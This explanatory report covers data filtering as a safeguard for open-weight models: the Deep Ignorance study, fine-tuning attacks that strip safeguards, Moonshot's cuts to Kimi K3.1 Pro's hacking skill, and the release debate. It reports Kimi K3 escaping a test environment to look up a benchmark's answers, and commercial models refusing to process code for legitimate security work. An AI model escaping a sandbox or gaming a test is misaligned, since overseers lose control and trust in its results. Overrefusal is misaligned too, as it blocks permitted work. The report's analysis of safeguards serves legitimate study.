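Refusals are a weak safeguard in an open model because anyone can train them away. EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model instead. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological weapons. Prime Intellect helped them with hardware faults on the cluster they used.

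The researchers' software flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the total. The strictest version discarded all of these. A milder version used a small language model to identify and keep the harmless ones during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

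The researchers measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related but fairly harmless biology. The standard set was too easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer would get 46% right, against 25% by chance. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested the models without showing them the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that test.

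The researchers then tried to undo the safeguards by training the models further. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the dangerous material, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Training on unrelated text also quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading older safeguard, but did not give the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

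The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $136 at $4 an hour per chip, so an attacker could afford to run it for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, because the question set and biology texts they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. They don't know how much data an attacker would need.

Filtered models could still answer questions well if the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers trained the models further and then supplied the answer in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right document gains less from the model.

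The other weakness is that filtering doesn't make a model less willing to do harm. Studies of toxic text found that models trained without it were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or eagerness to comply. Filtering is therefore compatible with Nous's position, since a developer could release a model that almost never refuses but knows little about making a pathogen. But none of this has been shown at the scale of a leading model, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models were weaker than other open models of their size.

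When one organization trains a model, it controls what text the model sees. In a decentralized run open to strangers, a contributor could train on the forbidden text and submit the resulting update, unless the network checked what each machine had used. At the pace of one Covenant-72B participant, processing 305 million tokens would take only about nine hours.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

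Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Before publishing the weights in early November 2026, the company removed security-related data from both stages of training where the hacking skill had appeared, but kept general coding tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

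In the test Maier describes, the model receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to gain the ability to run any code on the target. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. However, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 succeeded on only 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since that model.

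Other tests also show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong at cyberattacks. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that it scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser, compared with 83 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts it only a few points behind Mythos 5 on a key test. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected organizations in June, and five months later anyone could download a model close to it.

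Filtering probably worked better in the biology experiment because facts about pathogens appear in relatively few documents, whereas breaking into software draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer. A company that wants to sell a coding model can't remove that understanding. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much of the lost skill a user could restore by training the model on security data.

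Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle is looser than it sounds because the permitted level rises whenever a closed lab releases something stronger, and closed models come with monitoring and filters that open weights lack. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, which supports the argument that K3.1 Pro added little new danger, but every developer can make that argument once one competitor has gone further.

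### The argument over permissive release

Supporters of permissive release say that users should decide what a model does on their own machines. Refusals can prevent harm, but they can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when commercial models would not process the code from an attack on its servers. Moonshot similarly argues that people who own old, rarely reviewed software could now check its security themselves. Having many developers also means there is no central censor, because people can retrain a model that refuses to discuss a subject or use another company's.

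Open weights also let outside researchers scrutinize models. EleutherAI published its models with and without filtering so that others could study the difference, and outsiders couldn't run its 10,000-step attack on a model available only through a company's website. Scrutiny is a strong reason to give researchers weights, but it doesn't require releasing them to everyone.

User control has practical limits for the strongest models. IT之家 calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed. Holding it in memory would take nearly sixty 24-gigabyte gaming cards. Most users will therefore rely on a company that runs the model, though they can choose which one.

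Opponents emphasize that a developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter and applied it to every user. Moonshot could publish a safer version of Kimi, but people could keep using the old one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten tries, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

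Constantin writes that in August Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, so the discovery came too late to affect the release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. Hackers have already used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, according to findings by the security company CrowdStrike that Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

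Developers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, searched for security flaws and warned the affected organizations before it released GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent cut the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. These measures suit cyberattacks, where defenders can repair a flaw before attackers get the model, but a short delay would do much less against a pathogen.

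The Chinese government may soon limit these choices. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the draft could also restrict overseas use of language models it considers "world-leading". Decentralists could fairly cite this as evidence for Long's warning that free releases depend on people who can end them. But the government is responding to a real danger, and a decentralized network that trained an equally capable model would create the same danger, with nobody able to withhold the model.
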